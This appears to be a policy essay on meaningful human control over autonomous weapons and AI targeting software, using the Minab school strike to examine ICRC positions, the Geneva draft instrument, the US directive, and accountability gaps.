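The restrictions the ICRC wants to add would not have protected the school at Minab. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) covers only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and explicitly excludes decision-support software. The existing duty to verify targets still applies.

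Tracking identifies the mistake more clearly, because the building's record was not updated when the building changed. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a system can track the nearest person's reasons perfectly while failing to track those of more distant people. The missile hits the building at the coordinates, as the launch crew intends, but the commander meant to attack a barracks, and the building is no longer one.

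The strike probably fails the tracing test in a way that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven foresaw. They describe programmers who know a system's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the system. Palantir has denied responsibility for the data in Maven, and some Centcom staff reportedly expected the software to flag old intelligence. If senior officers knew that records were old, as CNN's sources claim, the strike would come closer to passing the tracing test but would still fail the tracking test.

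Human control over the anti-ship missile depends largely on where and when the crew fire it. Article 36 argues that a larger area and a longer flight mean less control, although a stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a smaller area on land. Doubling the age of a ship's last known position quadruples the area the seeker must search, but none of the four versions sets a maximum area.

Under the ICRC's approach, a missile is autonomous if it searches an area for anything that fits a general profile, but not merely because it locks on to a target that the crew defined in advance. Before launching an autonomous missile, the crew would have to judge every strike that its seeker might make. According to the ICRC, a commander who activates such a weapon where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it is making an indiscriminate attack under existing law. The same reasoning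 would apply to trawlers in a fishing ground.

A seeker that relies on a strong echo has the same problem as the wolf-recognition software that relied on snow. The echo often accompanies the right target but doesn't identify it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would allow designers to change the surroundings instead of improving the seeker. They suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot safely deal with cyclists. A navy could similarly restrict the missile to waters that it has confirmed are free of civilian vessels.

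Article 36 accepted in 2013 that ships already carried automatic defences against missiles. Supporters argued that these were lawful because operators understood the sensors and controlled where and for how long the systems operated, but Article 36 complained that British doctrine did not specify how to set such limits. Horowitz and Scharre count these defences as under meaningful human control and report that at least 30 countries have them, but they also cite the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as a real example of the accountability gap. The two positions are compatible because their third component of meaningful human control includes training, and a force can lose control of an acceptable weapon by training crews to trust it too much.

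### Why approval may verify nothing

All of these versions are meant to exclude approval given without independent judgment. Horowitz and Scharre imagine someone who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. An officer who approves targets after reading only the software's label is in much the same position, even though the log records a human decision for every strike.

The value of an approval depends on whether the officer would have refused a wrong target. An officer who is as likely to approve a civilian building as a military one leaves the proportion of wrong targets unchanged, on average. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 buildings on a target list have become civilian. An officer who rejects 5 per cent of the list at random approves 950 targets, of which 19 are civilian, still 2 per cent. An officer who checks recent images and rejects 18 of the 20, while approving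 95 per cent of the military buildings, approves about 930 targets, of which two are civilian. Both officers would satisfy a rule that required only a person's approval.

Moving the approval closer to the attack doesn't solve this problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a dispute in which Peter Asaro argues that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while Mark Roorda argues that NATO's targeting procedures can provide enough control beforehand. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), research by Merel Ekelhof shows that control is spread across the targeting cycle rather than located at the trigger. Minab is a difficult case for both sides. The many steps in the American targeting process did not prevent the strike on the school, and neither would a last-minute decision by someone who read the same false record.

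A checklist by Boutin and Woodcock, reproduced in *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), comes closer because it has a force define and validate its targets and restrictions. But "validate" would need a stricter meaning than it has in the 2018 US manual, where the board largely assumes that the target's record is correct.

### Objections and replies

Critics often say meaningful human control is too vague a standard to settle anything. Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a definition it could become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, recommends the standard for all weapons a state develops or deploys, but calls it "useless, and potentially harmful" without further refinement and proposes a three-factor test. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes the concept as still relatively vague and contested in law.

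Article 36 replies that critics of the word "meaningful" miss the point, because "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states agreed on details. In a later paper, it calls "meaningful human control" a "placeholder". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, argue that specifying what people must do is more productive than further argument over the definition of an autonomous weapon. This is a good defence of the phrase as a subject for negotiation, but a captain deciding whether to fire needs to know how old a ship's reported position may be, which the phrase does not specify.

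The philosophical version is more precise but leaves open whose reasons a system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about which reasons matter may also disagree about whether a system meets the conditions for control. They also point out that control does not make an attack lawful. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war, and it does what the commander wants, the attack can satisfy both the tracking and tracing conditions and still be a crime, although tracing would at least make the commander responsible for it.

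A strict standard might also forbid defences that save lives. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on autonomous weapons, demanded that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that the abort requirement would outlaw most projectiles, since even a thrown rock cannot be recalled. The demand for deliberation is just as hard to meet at sea. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 15 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres per second, the crew have 50 seconds before impact.

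The ICRC describes human-supervised defences against missiles as existing practice and does not propose banning them. However, its rule against using autonomous weapons where civilians are present would, if read literally, prevent Iron Dome from firing automatically over a city it protects. A better rule for air defence would concern civilians in the airspace and where debris is likely to fall. That rule would still have required Iran to close Tehran's airspace before putting a battery in automatic mode there.

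Some critics also object that people make mistakes, so requiring human control could lead to more deaths if a machine makes fewer mistakes. The *Vincennes* crew misread accurate data, and Heller's comparison between soldiers and machines also supports this objection. Defenders give reasons for human control that do not depend only on error rates. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, argues that human control protects human dignity and accountability as well as compliance with the law.

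Article 36 adds that the law of war places its duties on people, who have to judge each attack. If a commander could approve a month of strikes by hundreds of machines as a single "attack", that one human judgement would cover so much that it would protect hardly anyone. This argument holds even if the machines are accurate, because the risk to civilians depends on where and when a force uses them.

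People can also keep control of a strike while leaving a machine the tasks it does better. A navy could let a missile's reliable seeker distinguish between ships and still make the captain responsible for keeping the missile out of fishing grounds. The objection that people make mistakes is strongest against a rule that lets them overrule accurate software without giving them better evidence.

### "Appropriate human judgment"

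Instead of "meaningful human control", the United States directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz and Scharre summarise its supporting requirements as realistic testing, clear displays, time limits on operation, safeguards against tampering, training, and procedures for switching functions on and off. Britain's 2022 policy uses similar wording and rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The campaign group Article 36, in *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, welcomed the recognition that there is a line to draw but said the policy lacked detail.

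"Judgment" can end at launch, whereas "control" suggests some influence afterwards. The frigate's captain exercises judgment in deciding to fire but has no control over which vessel the seeker selects. "Appropriate" also allows the requirement to vary, which makes sense when one crew has 50 seconds and another has months. Article 36 prefers "meaningful" partly because it expresses a general principle that does not depend on context. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing control with command, to ease the tension between keeping people in charge and gaining the benefits of autonomy.

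A commander can exercise sincere judgment, control or command on the basis of a false record, so none of these phrases would have protected the school. Marijan notes that diplomats now also speak of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". She argues that what matters is whether the conditions of an operation allow people to judge at all, or their judgment becomes "procedural".

### Practical measures

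The most direct remedy for an outdated target list is to show the date of the latest intelligence beside each target and block approval once it passes a set age. A warning alone may not work, since officers reportedly ignored warnings before the Minab strike. If 300 of 1,000 targets are past the limit and each takes two hours to recheck, the work takes 600 hours, or three days for 25 analysts working eight-hour shifts. An army that chooses when to start a war can make time for this, but one under attack may not be able to. The date must also be that of an actual check of how people use the building, because a new image that nobody examines would make the record look current without correcting it. The equivalent for an anti-ship missile is a maximum age for the target ship's last known position, though the navy would lose some chances to fire.

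Naming one approver for each target addresses the diffusion of responsibility. Horowitz and Scharre think meaningful control would in practice require "a clearly identifiable person" who decides to use lethal force. If each approval takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets require 21 officers each working an eight-hour shift, so the rule would slow a large campaign or require additional senior staff. It could also turn the named officer into a moral crumple zone. To prevent this, the officer needs access to all the evidence and the authority to refuse, and the record should also name whoever set the pace of approvals and whoever certified the intelligence.

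Logs help investigators find where an error began, as the data tapes from the *Vincennes* did. For software-assisted targeting, a useful log would include what the officer saw, which images were available and how long the folder stayed open, because a record of the final click reveals very little. A missile with a homing seeker would need a radio link to save its sensor data, which adds to the cost and may reveal the missile to the enemy. Storing logs is comparatively cheap, but they don't help victims' families if only the armed force can read them.

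Requiring officers to record their reasons for approving each target is meant to make approval more than a click. Skitka's flight-simulator study supports this requirement. At two minutes per target, writing the reasons adds about 33 hours to a list of 1,000. Officers may paste in the same sentence each time, so someone independent needs to read a sample and ask to see the evidence. Marijan wants legal advisers, as well as operators and commanders, to provide documentation that covers the whole life of a system and is open to independent review.

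The ability to abort a missile in flight lets people act on information that arrives after launch. It would have helped the school only if someone with access to the missile had learned of the mistake. It is more promising when a seeker locks onto the wrong target, if the missile sends back a picture. But if the target comes into view 10 kilometres away and the missile is flying at 300 metres per second, the crew has only about 33 seconds to act, and an enemy can jam the link. For air defence, a stronger measure is a launcher that cannot fire without a code from headquarters. This would have stopped the Iranian operator who fired at flight 752 after losing contact with his superiors, but it would also leave a battery defenceless when an enemy cut its communications.

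An independent inquiry addresses the failure to hold anyone accountable after a strike, which human control before launch cannot fix. Investigators need the power to read classified files and question officers, and a deadline for publishing at least the cause of the strike. The military would lose some secrecy, and witnesses may say less if they fear prosecution. Civil aviation reduces that fear by separating accident investigations, which establish causes, from proceedings that assign blame. An armed force could do the same, but victims' families would then need a second body with the power to order punishment or compensation. A government is more likely to agree to both bodies before a war than after a mistaken strike, when it already knows what the files contain.

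## What states have agreed, and what their own rules require

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 but have not agreed on a treaty or on outside investigations of mistaken strikes. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft an "instrument", a deliberately vague word that could mean a binding treaty or a political declaration. For now, anyone who has to answer for a wrong strike does so under the general law of war and their own country's rules.

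### How one state can block a treaty

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Each of its protocols limits a type of weapon. The existing ones cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Campaigners and many governments want another protocol for autonomous weapons.

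Diplomats met informally until 2016, when the member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to all of them. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that accountability cannot pass to machines. In 2023 the member states asked it to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which allowed governments that wanted a treaty and those that opposed one to work on the same text. The group met for 30 days over three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

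All these decisions require consensus, so a single member state's objection can block new measures, as Khaama Press explains. A state can object to the text, the start of negotiations or the finished protocol. It can also agree only if a clause is deleted. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes other tactics from past meetings, such as refusing to confirm the rules of procedure and blocking observers. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the campaigner Verity Coyle accuses some states of "weaponizing" consensus.

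The advantage of consensus is that any protocol would start with the agreement of the United States, Russia and China, which all belong to the convention. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions gave up on consensus and negotiated separate treaties in 1997 and 2008, but those three countries joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might influence manufacturers and allied armies. It would not bind the United States or Russia, so it would do little to help the family of someone killed by one of their missiles.

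### What counts as an autonomous weapon

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025), a draft by governmental experts, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still meets the definition if an operator has set the parameters of its targets, or if it destroys objects without killing anyone.

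The experts refined the definition in September. On the last day, the chair read out the group's understanding of it, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Whether the definition covers a system depends on what the system can do, whatever its designers built it for. But the definition apparently excludes an attack on a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen. If they give the weapon only a category of target and it selects which objects to attack, the definition covers it.

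This definition is hard to apply to the strike on the fishing boat. The frigate's crew chose one particular corvette, which suggests that the attack falls outside the definition. But the missile could also select a ship without them, and it did. If the crew had sent the same missile to find any enemy corvette in the area, the definition would clearly apply. The American directive is similarly hard to apply to seekers.

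Sari (2026), a legal paper on the Geneva dispute over the words "identify" and "select", proposes examining how the operator and the system divide the work of verifying a target. Sari splits the duty to verify into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging whether the target is lawful and picking out the individual object. The frigate's crew did the first three for the corvette, but the seeker did the fourth and picked out another vessel. Sari argues that the duty applies to the object actually selected. On that view, correctly identifying the corvette was not enough, and a court could ask what the crew did to prevent the seeker from selecting another vessel.

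### What the draft prohibits and what it regulates

The December draft follows what diplomats call a two-tier approach. It prohibits using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. It also prohibits using any autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as that law requires.

States may use other autonomous weapons under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure this, they should keep each weapon under a responsible chain of command and limit its target types, area and duration of operation, and number of attacks. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission and be able to deactivate it in time. The draft contains no figures, so a navy would still have to decide the maximum search area.

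The prohibitions add little, because existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. The second tier is more specific, but most of its measures are ones that states "should" take. The experts also removed several clauses before finishing. The table shows the main changes, based on the chair's explanations, comments on the July draft in ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

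| Subject | Earlier drafts | Change by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Types of target | Only military objects | Limit removed by July |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if nobody could use the weapon lawfully | Paragraph removed |
| Design and development | Prohibitions and measures apply | References removed |
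| Legal scope | International law in general | Law of war only |
| Ethics | "Due regard" for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
| Technical standards | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | All four terms removed |

According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Some objections concerned legal wording. On 3 September, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" in the paragraph on manufacture because it sounded like a treaty (transcript, United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). He feared that "should" would weaken existing duties, so he deleted the paragraph. Some delegations also objected that the law of war does not define terms such as "traceability". He tried to clarify these terms, but they were dropped on the final night.

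Losing traceability could make it harder to hold anyone to account. If a navy had to be able to trace why its missile selected a vessel, investigators might be able to explain the deaths on the fishing boat. They might also learn whether the fault lay with the seeker's settings, the information the crew gave it or the decision to fire there.

The Red Cross (ICRC) supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted to add two limits it had proposed, the ban on autonomous weapons that target people and the restriction of other targets to objects that are military by nature. It illustrates the second with a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus might be a lawful target during that trip, but an autonomous weapon could strike it after it has returned to civilian use. Warships do not normally change use like this. This restriction would probably not prevent an attack on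 a former barracks still listed as a barracks, because the attackers would believe it was military by nature.

### Who would have to answer

The December draft keeps states, parties to a conflict and individuals responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons. It requires states to ensure individual accountability, including by keeping these weapons under a responsible human chain of command. States should also provide understandable controls and train the people who use the weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (March 2026) welcomed the measures on controls and training but argued that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

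These clauses would stop a government from blaming a machine, but they do not settle whether the programmer, the commander or the official who approved the weapon should answer for a particular mistake. Because people are responsible for "their decisions", if a captain made a reasonable decision, there might be no one who has to answer for the mistake.

The draft also requires "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations, so the armed force would investigate itself. The clause does not require it to publish the findings, hear from victims or compensate them. On 3 September the chair said he had reduced one paragraph, probably this one, to its essence to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters". An unpublished inquiry like the Pentagon's into the Minab strike might satisfy such a rule.

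### Why the text would not cover Minab

The draft does not mention decision-support systems such as Maven, and the missiles fired at Minab apparently did not select the school themselves. A treaty based on this text would therefore not have applied to the strike, although it would have called on states to reduce automation bias in the weapons it covers.

The definition could even encourage governments to avoid the treaty's new limits by adding a person who approves targets without checking them. Suppose a force connects its targeting software directly to a missile battery. The limits apply if the software selects and attacks targets without a person. They probably do not apply if an officer has to click "approve" for each target, because the officer has intervened, even if the click takes two seconds.

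Extending the treaty to all software that supports targeting decisions would create another problem, because the treaty would then cover even a spreadsheet of coordinates. Negotiators could avoid this by regulating an action instead of a technology, for example by prohibiting strikes on any building whose use nobody has checked within a set period. That rule would have applied to the Minab strike whether or not anyone used AI. But it would belong in general law on targeting, which the Geneva group has no mandate to rewrite.

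### The November compromise

Support for negotiations had grown by the time the member states met for their review conference on 16 November 2026. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, and in September Human Rights Watch counted 76. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the convention, more than half its membership.

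Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules relatively soon. But the proposal did not win consensus, and the conference ended on 21 November with a compromise.

Under the compromise, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. It may recommend a binding protocol, according to A News. The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", as its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The change lets opponents of a treaty take part without conceding that they are negotiating one. It also means that the group could finish on time without settling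 whether the instrument will be binding.

Reports differ on who resisted the stronger mandate. Reuters listed the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Khaama Press. The Swiss broadcaster RTS mentioned only the United States and Russia, according to Yeni Şafak. A Swissinfo report excerpted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) named the United States as one of several opponents. The Associated Press attributed the claim about the United States and Russia to advocacy groups, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). All of these accounts include the United States, and they are compatible if each lists only some of the opponents.

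Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. She was also disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the convention's existing rules. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, warned that delay puts civilians at risk, and her coalition called the mandate "watered-down".

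### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides such matters by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding. The first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons dates from November 2023 (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). The First Committee, in which all member states discuss disarmament, adopted the second in 2024 by 161 votes to 3 with 13 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). The committee's vote in November 2025 was 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). A month later the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions (catalogue entry for UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

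In October 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee for a further resolution, which the Red Cross described as a call to negotiate an instrument. Only about 100 countries supported binding rules in Geneva a month later. One reason for the difference is that the Assembly has 193 members and the convention only 128. Another may be that an "instrument" need not be binding, so a government could support the resolution and still oppose a treaty.

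### Is existing law enough?

Russia argued against new rules at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said that the law of war already applies fully to weapons with artificial intelligence, and that he saw no convincing argument for more restrictions. He also claimed that such weapons can reduce harm, and said that each state should decide how people control them.

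American officials have also argued that autonomous weapons could protect civilians by reducing misidentification and better detecting likely civilian harm, according to a law article (Cherry, 2021). If so, a broad ban could leave armed forces using less accurate weapons. But without published error rates, outsiders cannot check whether a particular weapon deserves an exception to the ban.

Austria replied at the same meeting that leaving the matter to each state would produce a "myriad of national approaches" and undermine the law. Human Rights Watch and its partners add that autonomous weapons will be harder to limit once armies depend on them. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could obtain these weapons, according to A News.

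The Minab strike supports part of each side's argument. The duty to verify targets already covered it, but new rules on autonomous weapons would not have. The families lack a way to enforce the existing rules.

More specific rules could still make violations easier to prove. Whether a commander took "all feasible precautions" depends on what staff knew and how much time they had, and the records of both are usually classified. If a treaty banned autonomous anti-ship missiles within 50 kilometres of a fishing fleet, satellite images and ship-tracking data might be enough to show a breach. The current draft contains no rule that outsiders could check so easily.

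States that accepted the September text also disagree about what it means. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and does not require constant human control of a weapon. It also said the group's work should not become the basis of a binding treaty. Austria called the text a solid basis for negotiating such a treaty.

### The American directive and manual

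The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is probably the most detailed public national policy on autonomous weapons. It covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection" (CNAS annotated copy, 2023), which include many homing missiles. It does not cover systems that are not weapons, such as Maven.

The directive requires some autonomous weapons to pass a senior review before development and another before deployment. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both reviews, along with the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. If the record becomes public, people can identify who allowed a weapon into service.

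The directive exempts many weapons from the review. These include semi-autonomous weapons, such as a homing missile fired at a target the operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The frigate's missile and a Patriot battery guarding a base could therefore enter service without that review, although the Pentagon would still have to test them and assess their legality.

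After deployment, those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war. The directive does not specify who investigates a mistaken strike or whether the three officials must explain their approval. It is an internal order, so the review the White House ordered in June 2026 could change it without a vote in Congress.

The April 2026 revision of the joint targeting manual covers more of what went wrong at Minab than the directive does, because it deals with planning as well as weapons. It also assigns responsibility more directly, since it reportedly keeps commanders responsible whatever automated tool they use. But this is fair only if the military tells commanders how old the intelligence is and how often the software is wrong, and lets them refuse a target when this information is missing. Victims' families cannot use the manual to demand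 an explanation.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who should limit the military use of AI. Anthropic's terms excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, arguing that a supplier should not dictate how the military operates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models are too unreliable to operate weapons without human involvement.

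On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

The attack on Iran began the day after Trump's order, while Claude was still part of Maven. Anthropic's exclusion did not apply to the strike on the school because people had formally approved the targets. The two sides had been arguing about weapons that fire without a person, but the known failures at Minab involved people relying on old records.

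The Pentagon has a good argument that elected governments should decide how to use force. But a company that knows its model is unreliable can also reasonably refuse a use it considers dangerous, just as an engineer can refuse to certify a bridge. Neither position would make anyone accountable to victims. If the Pentagon broke a contract with Anthropic, the company might have a claim against the government, but the family of a child killed in the strike would not.

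OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI says the Pentagon may not use the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or official policy requires human control. Since the Pentagon writes that policy, it could relax the limit without renegotiating the contract.

### What Congress has required and proposed

Laws passed in 2023 and 2024 require the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09 and to report each year on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Lawmakers can use these reports to question officials, but the laws do not assign responsibility for a strike on the wrong target.

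In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would prohibit the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without a person's authorisation. The bill would turn part of a Pentagon policy into law, so a defence secretary could no longer revoke that part alone. It would not have prevented the strike on Minab, because people authorised that strike. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session begins in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

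The pending clauses that would force the Pentagon to hand over the Minab report are narrower, but they come closer to accountability because they concern a real strike and a named official. They would not create a general duty to investigate future strikes or publish the findings.

### China, Russia and Britain

China told the September meeting that it supports continuing to develop rules within the convention and wants a new mandate that everyone can accept. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, China distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon would be lethal, act without any human intervention, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, an off switch is enough to make it acceptable. China is not known to have published a national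 rule as detailed as the American directive, or one that determines who is accountable for a mistaken strike.

Russia opposes new rules, but its earlier papers for the group placed responsibility on the official who gives an autonomous weapon its mission and orders its use. That would at least prevent a commander from blaming a drone like the V2U for its choice of target. But the principle leaves out the people who designed or tested the drone, and Russian authorities would decide whether to investigate the official.

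Britain welcomed the experts' report and asked for a mandate with "broad support", but did not tell the September meeting whether the result should be binding. The British defence ministry's 2024 AI rules require the ministry's main organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for managing the risks. The rules are not limited to weapons, so they can cover decision-support software. The officer would be an obvious person to question if British software kept a school on a target list, but the rules do not give the school's families a right to ask the questions or see the answers.
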